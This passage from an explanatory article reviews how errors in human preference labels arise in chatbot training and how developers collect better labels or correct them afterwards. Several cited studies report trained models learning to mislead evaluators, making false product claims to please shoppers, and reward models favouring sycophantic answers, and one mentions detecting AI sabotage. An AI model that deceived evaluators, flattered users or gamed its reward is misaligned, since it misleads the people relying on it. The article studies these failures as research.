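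The chatbot received only the opening of each passage. When the critics used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, it rated 86 to 88 percent of them insufficient. Without that information, the chatbot can raise its score only by arguing better. In the critics' runs of the original code, the chatbot learned to pick the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

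They then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer chatbot that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text.

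According to the critics, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate people who can't check everything. That is reasonable to study, but the paper never mentioned it and presented the set-up as standard practice. Readers would have assumed that the chatbot could at least see the passage.

The critique seriously weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary training. The false positive rate rose 24 points, probably much more than it would have if the chatbot could have earned its reward by being right. But the evaluators had the passages and still accepted more wrong answers after training, so the experiment does show what can happen when a reward can't distinguish truth from plausibility. A reward model has a similar limitation whenever a question depends on facts it hasn't learned.

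The critics didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the false positive rate would still rise in the corrected version. It could, because training might make a chatbot right more often while making its remaining mistakes more convincing. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment supports that claim.

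The programming task received less scrutiny. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. These flaws could explain some of the unreadable programs, but they seem less damaging than those in the reading task, since most descriptions were complete. However, the programming reward came from two automatic tests, not preference labels, so this result is only indirect evidence of what such labels do.

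### An assistant trained to satisfy shoppers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a similar effect in a different task. Their assistant helped users choose among three products. It had a sometimes incomplete table of each product's features, while the user could see only the prices. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In each of 3,600 scenarios, the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table.

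| What the table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 16 when the assistant had been told that the feature was missing, and the odds of an unsupported claim by about 21 when it had no information. Its estimates of which answer was most probable, measured with a multiple-choice version of the question, changed much less than its claims, so it had not simply lost track of the facts.

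This experiment doesn't depend on a shortened passage, since the assistant could see in the table that a feature was missing. It also fits the theory of amplification well, because a shopper is happier to hear that the cheapest product has everything they want and can't check whether it does. But the researchers designed the scenarios to create this conflict between pleasing the shopper and telling the truth, and an AI model classified the assistant's claims. The 67.9 percent figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots make false claims in ordinary use, where many users can check the answer or already know it.

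### Do these results apply to current models?

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the effects could now be larger or smaller. If a current chatbot often guesses or is unusually persuasive, preference labels may not be the cause.

Nahar and colleagues warn that raters' dislike of refusals could teach a chatbot to guess. But a model can also learn to guess from automatic scoring that gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", because a guess might earn points and can't score lower than "I don't know".

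Training on preference labels could also make a model more persuasive. Better knowledge, better reasoning or an instruction to persuade could do the same, and a persuasive argument can be entirely true. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them, then compare how often people accept each model's wrong answers.

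## How can labels be collected so that errors are caught?

Preference errors have different causes, and no single remedy addresses them all. Adding raters reduces random errors but can make systematic ones worse. To catch a convincing false answer, raters usually need an outside check, such as a source that settles the question or a program that tests the answer.

### More raters per pair

Suppose five raters judge each pair, the majority decides, and each rater independently errs 30 percent of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three of the five are wrong:

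P(majority wrong) = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

(There are 10 ways to pick which three raters err and 5 ways to pick which four do.) Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 30 to 16 percent. But if one answer is fluent but false and misleads each rater 60 percent of the time, the same formula gives an error rate of 68 percent, worse than a single rater's. Voting reduces errors only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

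The table shows what happens in a dataset where one pair in ten contains such a falsehood and the rest are ordinary.

| Raters per pair | Error on ordinary pairs | Error on polished falsehoods | Error on all pairs | Share of errors that favour polished falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 33% | 18% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% | 22% | 32% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% | 10% | 84% |

With 25 raters, the labels are far more accurate overall, but most of the remaining errors favour a polished falsehood. These errors also become more common, rising from 6 to 8.5 per 100 pairs, and training can amplify them because they are systematic.

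In practice, majority voting improves accuracy less than the formula for independent raters predicts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority of about five or six raters was right 80.6 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The most likely explanation is that some sentences misled most of the people who checked them.

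Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that voting brought a similar gain, from 43.5 to 49.9 percent accuracy, on questions that tested knowledge, reading and the ability to spot deception. On one set, in which people looked for signs of sabotage by an AI system, the vote did slightly worse than individuals (42.2 against 43.8 percent), but the difference was one question out of 64 and could easily be chance.

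### Agreement after filtering

Some projects collect several labels per item and discard the ones that differ most from the rest. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings per answer, and the company supplying the raters removed people who consistently disagreed with others. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with more than 40,000 pairs of answers and reported a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

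That figure is high partly because of the filter, as Wang and colleagues note. If five people toss coins, at least three of the coins will match, so keeping the three most similar results would always give perfect agreement. HelpSteer3's six-point scale makes the effect less extreme. But the figure doesn't show how often two new raters would agree, or how often they would be right. If only one rater looks up the facts, the filter may discard the only correct label.

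Having more careful judges audit the labels is a better safeguard. Dai and colleagues checked at least 10 percent of every batch from their labelling contractor, and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of the labels they checked. This catches careless work, but it catches convincing falsehoods only if the auditors look up facts that the raters didn't.

### Better questions

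Raters for *HelpSteer* (2023) scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, much as Coyne recommends. A rater can then credit the Mercury essay for its detail while marking it as incorrect, and the developer can decide how much each quality should count.

Raters may find it hard to score criteria separately. Dai and colleagues learned from their labelling team that crowdworkers could struggle to understand artificially separated criteria, so they wrote guides with examples to help them. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a separate score for correctness can still reflect a rater's general impression of the answer. A separate score also doesn't help raters who don't know the relevant facts, such as which planet is hottest.

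Raters can also judge one sentence at a time, which makes it harder to skim past a false claim. Jain and colleagues chose this method because it made reliable reference labels easier to collect. But it is slow: their raters initially averaged about 25 sentences an hour, so checking two ten-sentence answers at that pace would take about 48 minutes. A rater who looks only at individual sentences can also miss what an answer leaves out, such as a warning about a drug.

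Researchers can also specify in the instructions which quality matters most. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained models to follow a framework based on Islamic ethical and legal traditions, then had three senior scholars compare the results. Their guidelines put factual correctness first, followed by consistency with the framework, answering the question asked, completeness, reasoning and usefulness. The scholars were to treat invented citations, quotations, studies or statistics as especially severe errors that typically outweigh an answer's other merits, and to ignore headings and bold text.

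Raters could pick the better answer, or choose "Tie" only if both were good and "Both Fail" if both were seriously flawed. Under these rules, they should clearly prefer the one-line Venus answer to the Mercury essay.

The scholars still disagreed a lot, with a kappa of only 0.14. In one comparison, one scholar chose "Both Fail" 32 percent of the time, and the other two chose it 5 and 6 percent of the time. The winning model's answers averaged 340 words, against 152 for the other model's, and longer answers were more likely to win. This may have been fair, since the guidelines rewarded completeness and many of the questions needed context. But the study didn't test the scholars on answers with known errors, so it can't show whether the guidelines made them more accurate.

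The case for offering "Tie" and "Both Fail" is stronger because it doesn't depend on raters judging better. Raters who can call a tie don't have to guess, and in Findeis and colleagues' test with planted errors, guesses would have added many wrong labels. Wang and colleagues offered the option "Neither response is valid" and dropped any pair that even one rater marked this way. This loses some usable pairs but avoids training a chatbot on the less bad of two wrong answers.

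Sencar and colleagues went further when they built their training data. Their experts rated each model's answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and wrote or edited a better one where necessary. In 91 percent of the resulting preference pairs, the preferred answer was one that an expert had written or edited. This gives the chatbot a good answer to learn from even when none of the models gave one. However, seven experts took about a year to build the whole dataset. Adding the preference pairs also did not clearly improve on training with the experts' example answers alone. The scholars preferred the model trained on both kinds of data 28 percent of the time and the model trained only on example answers 21 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

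### Raters who can check the facts

If raters miss errors because they don't know the subject, a developer can hire people who do. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and those who judged answers in languages other than English had to be fluent in the language. Wang and colleagues encouraged the raters to search the web, banned AI tools and asked for a short written reason for each choice.

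Reward models trained on these labels scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier reward models. These scores are better evidence of the labels' quality than the raters' agreement, because both benchmarks use answer pairs from outside the dataset. They don't show how much the specialists contributed, since HelpSteer3 was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and covered more kinds of task. SciArena's researchers marked down bad citations, which is some further support for using experts.

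In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required raters to check factual claims with a search engine and to have an AI model run any code whose correctness was in question. Raters could consult AI models on other matters but had to make the final decision themselves. The team reports that each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The quickest pairs presumably didn't involve facts, since 10 seconds is too little time to look much up.

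The team also directed labelling toward pairs that its reward model was likely to get wrong. In each of eight rounds, it compared the reward model's choices with the human labels and found new pairs similar to those the model had got wrong. AI models then labelled the new pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide. This method extends a small number of careful labels to more pairs, but it also spreads any mistakes in those labels.

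Practice and time also seem to help. When Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking task with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, a larger improvement than majority voting produced. The raters may have learned to search better, but they also seem to have slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour to an average of 13 across the later experiments. Some of those experiments included AI help, so the speeds aren't strictly comparable. Weaker raters may also have dropped out, and some people may have seen the same sentences before.

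Even experienced people with plenty of time miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed programs written by ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and read reference manuals, yet they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI models did. The researchers blamed short reviews most, then gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

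It is harder to tell how much paying for accuracy helps. Wen and colleagues paid all their evaluators a bonus for correct judgements, so their experiment can't show how the evaluators would have done without it.

### What labels cost

Published prices show why developers rarely pay for careful checking. The table compares human and AI labels in three studies: *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), on choosing between summaries; *HRLAIF* (2024), on comparing chatbot answers; and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), on identifying what a text praises or criticises.

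| Study | Human cost | AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 per comparison | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 per comparison by three raters | About ¥0.01 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | £0.41 per text labelled by three crowdworkers | $0.36 with a leading commercial model, at most $0.0025 with a self-hosted one |

(The ¥0.01 is ¥0.35 for ranking nine answers to a prompt, divided by the 36 pairs they form. *HRLAIF* puts the human cost for all 36 at about ¥150, though at ¥6.3 each they would come to about ¥227.)

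AI labels are usually much cheaper than human labels, but in the 2026 figures a leading model can cost nearly as much as crowdworkers. Liu and colleagues' human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, including any necessary searches.

Thorough expert review costs far more. At an assumed $30 an hour, one of the 50-minute code reviews would cost $25. HelpSteer3 needed at least three specialist judgements for each of its 40,476 pairs, or more than 120,000 in total. Even at five minutes per judgement, that would take more than 10,000 hours. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to save experts for audits and subjects where ordinary raters often fail.

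### AI help for human raters

An AI model's criticisms of an answer can help a rater catch mistakes they would have missed. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). With the criticisms, raters found flaws in 78 percent of model-written answers, compared with 54 percent without them, and gave an average rating of 4.9 instead of 5.6. They did not take appreciably longer.

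Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make a judgement more accurate. Minor criticisms increased the most, while criticisms about accuracy rose only modestly. Raters also edited just 15 percent of the AI criticisms they used, so any mistakes in the rest would have ended up in their reviews.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the location of these errors was known. They then trained a model called CriticGPT to write reviews of such programs. Other contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer imaginary bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than the reviews contractors wrote without help.

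The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the criticism, and in 24 percent of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without criticisms, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

This suggests that the first raters had missed many errors, but the 24 percent overstates how much the criticisms helped people see them. It includes only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than the rest, and some reviewers may have believed a false criticism. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics could add new consistent biases to the labels, and they didn't test whether labels made with CriticGPT's help lead to a better chatbot.

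What the AI shows raters makes a large difference. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences tested, more often than the human majority vote. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the team measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. On the 280 sentences where at most 62 percent matched, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. Using human votes for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

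The team then tried nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. Only showing the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people given this evidence were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than without help (64 against 62 percent). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right up to 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

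Overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent with votes from people who had seen the quotations. Some of the two-point gain may have come from practice, since the team collected these votes later from the same pool of raters. In a later round, votes without any help gave 90.3 percent. By then the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

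Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with AI suggestions. They showed people a small OpenAI model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 percent. They improved by 17 points when the model's answer was right but by only 5 points when it was wrong, and the 5-point gain could have been due to chance. They also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

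Combining people and AI added much less in this trial than in Jain and colleagues' work. The best combination scored 69.3 percent on the full set of questions, against 68.9 percent for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. On the deception tests, it was no better than chance.

The team also had the model split each question into parts and send the low-confidence parts to people. This helped with questions about long texts but failed on the deception tests. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the model created subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

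Raters' trust in AI may also affect how many errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI model's suggested labels for tables of emissions data. Those with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate and missed fewer of the model's errors. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, and more than half of the participants skipped the survey that measured them, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the trials above, in which AI help did the most harm when people accepted its conclusions without checking them.

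### AI judges

An AI judge, a language model that replaces the human rater, doesn't get tired and can look up every claim. Findeis and colleagues built one that split each answer into separate claims, searched the web for each, and used the results to choose between the answers. They also tested a simple GPT-4o judge that was told only to choose the better text. Adding web search raised its score on their planted-error test from 63 to 81 percent.

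A judge that used the same model with longer instructions, including one to write its own answer first, scored 78 percent without web search and 80 percent with it. So the longer instructions alone produced most of the improvement and made the judge about as accurate as the human raters.

Tools made a much larger difference for code. Findeis and colleagues paired a correct solution with an incorrect one by GPT-4 for each of 310 hard programming problems. Judges without tools picked the correct program 26 to 42 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They may have preferred GPT-4's style because most of them ran on closely related models. When the judge could run the programs, accuracy rose to about 71 or 72 percent, even with the weakest model.

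Running code didn't help on every task. On 116 maths problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, judges with tools were right only about 56 percent of the time, and the judge with longer instructions did better without tools. On simple programming tasks, where the best judges were already right more than 97 percent of the time, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. The researchers also examined 30 mistakes on general tasks. In 9 of them the system had chosen the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong with or without tools.

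AI judges share some of the biases of human raters and have others of their own. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI judges favour longer answers, can change their choice when the answers swap places, and prefer text like their own. The effect of order is easy to deal with. Liu and colleagues put the answers in random order, which turns a systematic error into a random one. They also combined the judgments of several models so that no single model's preferences would decide every label. But random ordering doesn't remove a preference for length, and combining models may not remove it either, because models trained on similar data may share it.

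AI judges also change their choices easily when challenged. *Aligning to Illusions* had models choose between answers from HH-RLHF, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median switching rate across 13 models was 91.4 percent. Most of the models could keep track of which answer they had chosen. When the experimenter calmly claimed that they had chosen the other one, 9 of the 15 models in that test accepted the claim no more than 1.5 percent of the time.

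Some models seemed to rely on their written reasons to identify what they had chosen. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52 percent of the time when its first reply contained only a choice, compared with 1.5 percent when the reply also gave reasons.

The 91 percent includes switches to a better answer, so it isn't the error rate of AI judges. Nobody argues with an AI judge that only labels pairs, so the weakness matters more when a person discusses a label with the judge before accepting it. Its agreement is then almost worthless as a second opinion, because the judge would probably have agreed with the opposite view too.

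### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preference labels. A program compares the chatbot's final answer with a known solution or runs its code against a set of tests, and training rewards the chatbot directly for passing. Such a check would reject 3.16 as the square root of 9, no matter how confident the explanation sounded.

*HRLAIF* shows why maths and similar problems need a different labelling method. Its basic AI labelling was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A hybrid method kept the same labelling for open questions and raised overall accuracy by 9.75 percent, while the cost per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

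Automatic checks are only as good as their tests. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, rewards for passing two easy tests led to programs that failed harder ones. Even a complete set of tests can miss things that people care about. Wang and colleagues asked their programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a good style, since a correct program can still be hard to maintain. As another example, they say that no simple rule can verify the creativity and pace that make a story engaging.

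Even a factual question with one right answer can be awkward to check by program. A program could search for the word "Venus" in answers to the planets question, but the Mercury essay would pass if it mentioned Venus in a comparison. The developer would have to make the chatbot state its final answer separately, but this doesn't work for a long reply with dozens of claims.

Where a program can reliably check whether answers are correct, a developer can still use preference labels to judge their other qualities. The program would first remove the wrong answers, and raters would then choose among the rest. Raters who prefer longer answers with headings could choose them without rewarding an error.

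## Can biased labels be corrected after they are collected?

Developers can correct some errors in labels they already have, but they need information that the labels don't contain, such as whether a long answer won for its length or its content. Every method therefore relies on an assumption. Cleaning the labels assumes that another judge can recognise the bad ones. Noise-tolerant training usually assumes that mistakes don't depend on an answer's style. Removing style from the reward assumes that the developer knows how much credit a feature such as length deserves.

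### Dropping or flipping suspect labels

To clean a dataset, a developer looks for labels that seem wrong, then either drops those pairs or flips their labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four datasets. Some methods used GPT-4o to score both answers and flagged the label if the rejected answer scored higher. Others made a similar comparison with reward models, and a few used only features of the text, such as the complexity of the prompt. Yeh and Li then trained a small Llama 3 chatbot with DPO on each version of the data.

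The most reliable method scored each pair with six public reward models and dropped the pair if more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher. The table shows how a separate reward model scored the answers of the resulting chatbots.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop pairs the committee suspects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
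| Flip those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Flipping the suspect labels was worse than leaving them unchanged on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so flipping the label only rewards a different bad answer. Some of the suspect labels were correct to begin with.

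Keeping only complex prompts clearly raised the score on two datasets, even though this filter doesn't use information about which answer raters preferred. Some of the benefit of cleaning therefore probably comes from removing bad prompts rather than from catching raters' mistakes.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they had no reference labels, so they can't say how many of the dropped labels were wrong. The reward model that scored the chatbots may also have similar preferences to the six reward models on the committee, in which case part of the improvement is only agreement between similar models. GPT-4o's comparisons also favoured the committee's data, but counting ties as successes raised the rates. When the researchers repeated the HelpSteer2 test with four other chatbots, the committee's cleaning lowered the average score of three of them.

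### When the cleaner has learned the same bias

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had more success with flipping in *RLTHF* (2025). They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then flipped every label it disagreed with. This changed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR, a dataset about summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one chatbot on the original labels and another on the labels after flipping, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each with the chatbot they had started from.

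| Labels used | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the reward model disagreed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be sampling error, but the gain on TL;DR could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping labels corrected more errors than it introduced.

The corrections may be right, but the method is circular. The reward model learned what a good answer looks like from the same labels it was correcting, so it could fix only the mistakes that went against the general pattern in those labels. If the mistakes were part of the pattern, it would treat the correct labels as errors.

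Suppose again that raters err on 30 percent of ordinary pairs and that one pair in ten contains a polished falsehood, which they choose 60 percent of the time. If a reward model learns both patterns perfectly, flipping the labels that differ from its predictions will correct every mistake on the ordinary pairs. But for every 100 pairs with a polished falsehood, the labels that differ will be the 40 correct ones. Flipping them would make all 100 labels wrong, and dropping them would leave only the 60 wrong ones. Flipping lowers the overall error rate from 33 to 10 percent, but every remaining error favours a polished falsehood. Taking the majority vote of an unlimited number of raters on each pair would give the same result.

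The win rate could therefore rise even if the bias became stronger, especially if the AI judge has the same bias. The researchers told the judge to favour concise answers, which probably reduced the advantage of long answers but not of confident ones.

The circularity also affects the paper's main result. In the full method, GPT-4o labels the data and people relabel only the pairs that a reward model flags as doubtful. With human labels for 6 percent of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. But the "human" labels and the labels used to measure accuracy both came from the flipped dataset, so the 89.6 percent partly measures agreement with the earlier reward model.

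A label-cleaning system that looks up facts, like the AI judge that Findeis and colleagues built, can use information that the raters lacked. It could find errors in the labels that a reward model trained on those labels can't.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong, but not which ones, can allow for this in training. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the recorded label. If a share e of labels has been flipped at random, the corrected loss is:

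corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(label) − e × L(flipped label)] / (1 − 2e)

Here L is the ordinary loss, which in the Bradley-Terry model is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability. In the planets example, the reward model gives Venus a 73 percent chance of winning, so the loss is 0.313 for a Venus label and 1.313 for a Mercury label. With an e of 0.2, the corrected losses are:

- Venus label: (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020
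- Mercury label: (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647

If Venus is the true preference, 80 percent of the recorded labels will be for Venus and 20 percent for Mercury. The average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, exactly the loss the model would have with perfect labels. The errors cancel over many labels, although the correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

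The correction becomes less stable as the label error rate, e, approaches one half. When e is 0.4, the formula multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 3 and subtracts twice the loss on the opposite label, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect. When e is 0.5, the formula divides by zero.

The formula fails when the error rate depends on style. Suppose raters err on 15 percent of ordinary pairs and 65 percent of pairs with a polished falsehood, and one pair in ten is of the second kind. The average error rate is 20 percent, so the developer correctly sets e to 0.2. If a share s of the recorded labels favours the true answer, the corrected training treats that share as (s − e) / (1 − 2e):

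| Kind of pair | Labels that favour the true answer | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 108% |
| Polished falsehood | 35% | 25% |

On ordinary pairs, the correction produces a share above 100 percent, which is impossible, and training pushes the model toward unlimited certainty. On polished falsehoods, it makes the labels more misleading. Using 0.65 for those pairs would fix the problem, but the developer would first have to identify which polished answers were false.

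Yeh and Li also trained chatbots with rDPO, a version of DPO that uses this kind of correction. On uncleaned data, these chatbots scored lower than the ordinary DPO ones on all four datasets. Dropping the committee's suspect pairs improved them every time, so the data still needed cleaning despite the correction. The low scores may reflect poor settings, since the benchmark wasn't designed to compare training methods.

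### Giving reliable raters more weight

When several people have labelled each pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this without any reference labels:

1. Estimate the true preference for each pair from the raters' votes.
2. Estimate how often each rater matches those preferences, and what kinds of mistake they tend to make.
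3. Estimate the preferences again, counting reliable raters more heavily.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters all choose the same answer, the pair gets a weight of 0.88 under the scaling the researchers preferred. If they split three to two, the weight is 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two chatbots and three training methods. Win rates on two AI-judged benchmarks rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, often by only a point or two. With Llama 3 and DPO on MultiPref, for example, the win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Part of the gain may come from dropping more data. The method classified 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple voting, and removed all of them. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify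 its raters, so the researchers treated each position in its list of ratings as if it belonged to one person.

Reliability weighting can handle raters with different error rates, but it assumes they make mistakes independently. Like other checks based on agreement, it can penalise the one rater who looks up the facts, and it gives the highest possible weight to a mistake that all the raters share. It therefore works well for correcting careless ratings but poorly for correcting a bias that most raters share.

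### Taking style out of the reward

A developer can leave the labels as they are and try to keep the reward model's learned bias from affecting the chatbot's training. Style control makes a similar adjustment to rankings, but these methods change what the chatbot learns. A length penalty subtracts points from an answer's score for each word. A reward model called ODIN scores length and quality separately, so that training can use only the quality score.

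A newer approach edits the reward model's internal features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) worked on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text before scoring it. To find the part that represents hedging, they averaged the activations for answers worded as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and, separately, for the same answers stated plainly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. They then removed the part of each new answer's activations that lay along that direction before the model computed the score.

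Five reward models were tested on questions with known answers. Before the edit, all five preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Their accuracy in choosing a right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer was hedged. A model that ranked "Venus" above the wrong answer "Mercury" could therefore rank "Mercury" above "I think it's Venus".

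After the edit, accuracy on correct but hedged answers improved. When a reward model could rank the plain answers correctly, it still scored the plain version higher than the hedged one. When it couldn't, it now scored the hedged version higher, which favours hedges where they are most useful.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers picked questions that each reward model could answer, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favored the wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues infer that the models' representation of agreement is mixed with useful information.

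Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) made a finer edit, called CIRM, in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They looked for individual neurons whose activity rose or fell with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the prompt. They fixed each one at its median value, so it no longer responded to the answer. They edited two reward models this way, changing less than 2 percent of the neurons in each.

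In one example, a chatbot was asked why leaves change colour in autumn. A long answer with bold text contained a made-up "autumn hormone", and a short one gave the correct explanation. The unedited reward model scored the false answer 0.016 points higher than the correct one, and the edited model scored it 0.063 points lower. This reversed the ranking, but by the Bradley-Terry formula the correct answer's predicted chance of being preferred rose only from just under 50 percent to just under 52 percent.

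Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, also chose which biases to correct. Their program learns an edit for each of several features, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For a new set of answers, it checks which features most affect the scores and applies the edits for those features, without knowing which answers are better. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8 to 50.8 percent on a set of Arena votes, and from 67.0 to 73.9 percent on a third benchmark.

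These are large gains, but the tests focus on cases where bias misleads the reward model. The Arena set contains pairs in which style favors one answer but voters chose the other, and nobody checked whether those voters were right. A reward model that simply gave stylish answers lower scores would do well on these pairs.

### When the correction overshoots

Researchers can use RM-Bench to measure the downsides of a correction. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs and the plainer style in its hard pairs. Shinoda and colleagues compared their edit with a length penalty and with length calibration, which estimates how much of a score comes from length and subtracts it. The table shows results for one of their reward models.

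| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Length calibration gained 30 points on the hard pairs and lost 29 on the easy ones. Tests on hard pairs alone would have made it look very successful, although it had only exchanged one kind of mistake for another. CIRM avoided that loss but had almost no effect on this reward model. Of the three methods, only the length penalty improved this model's overall accuracy, by less than 2 points. With the other reward model, CIRM gained 2 points on hard pairs and lost half a point on easy ones.

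Some developers have overcorrected for length bias when selecting training data. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on a wrong answer to a school maths problem and two versions of the correct answer, one about 170 words long and the other about 480. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, trained on data their developers had selected to remove the preference for length, favoured the short version and sometimes ranked the wrong answer above the long correct one. A maths solution gains little from padding, but a reward model that penalises length will also undervalue explanations that need the space.

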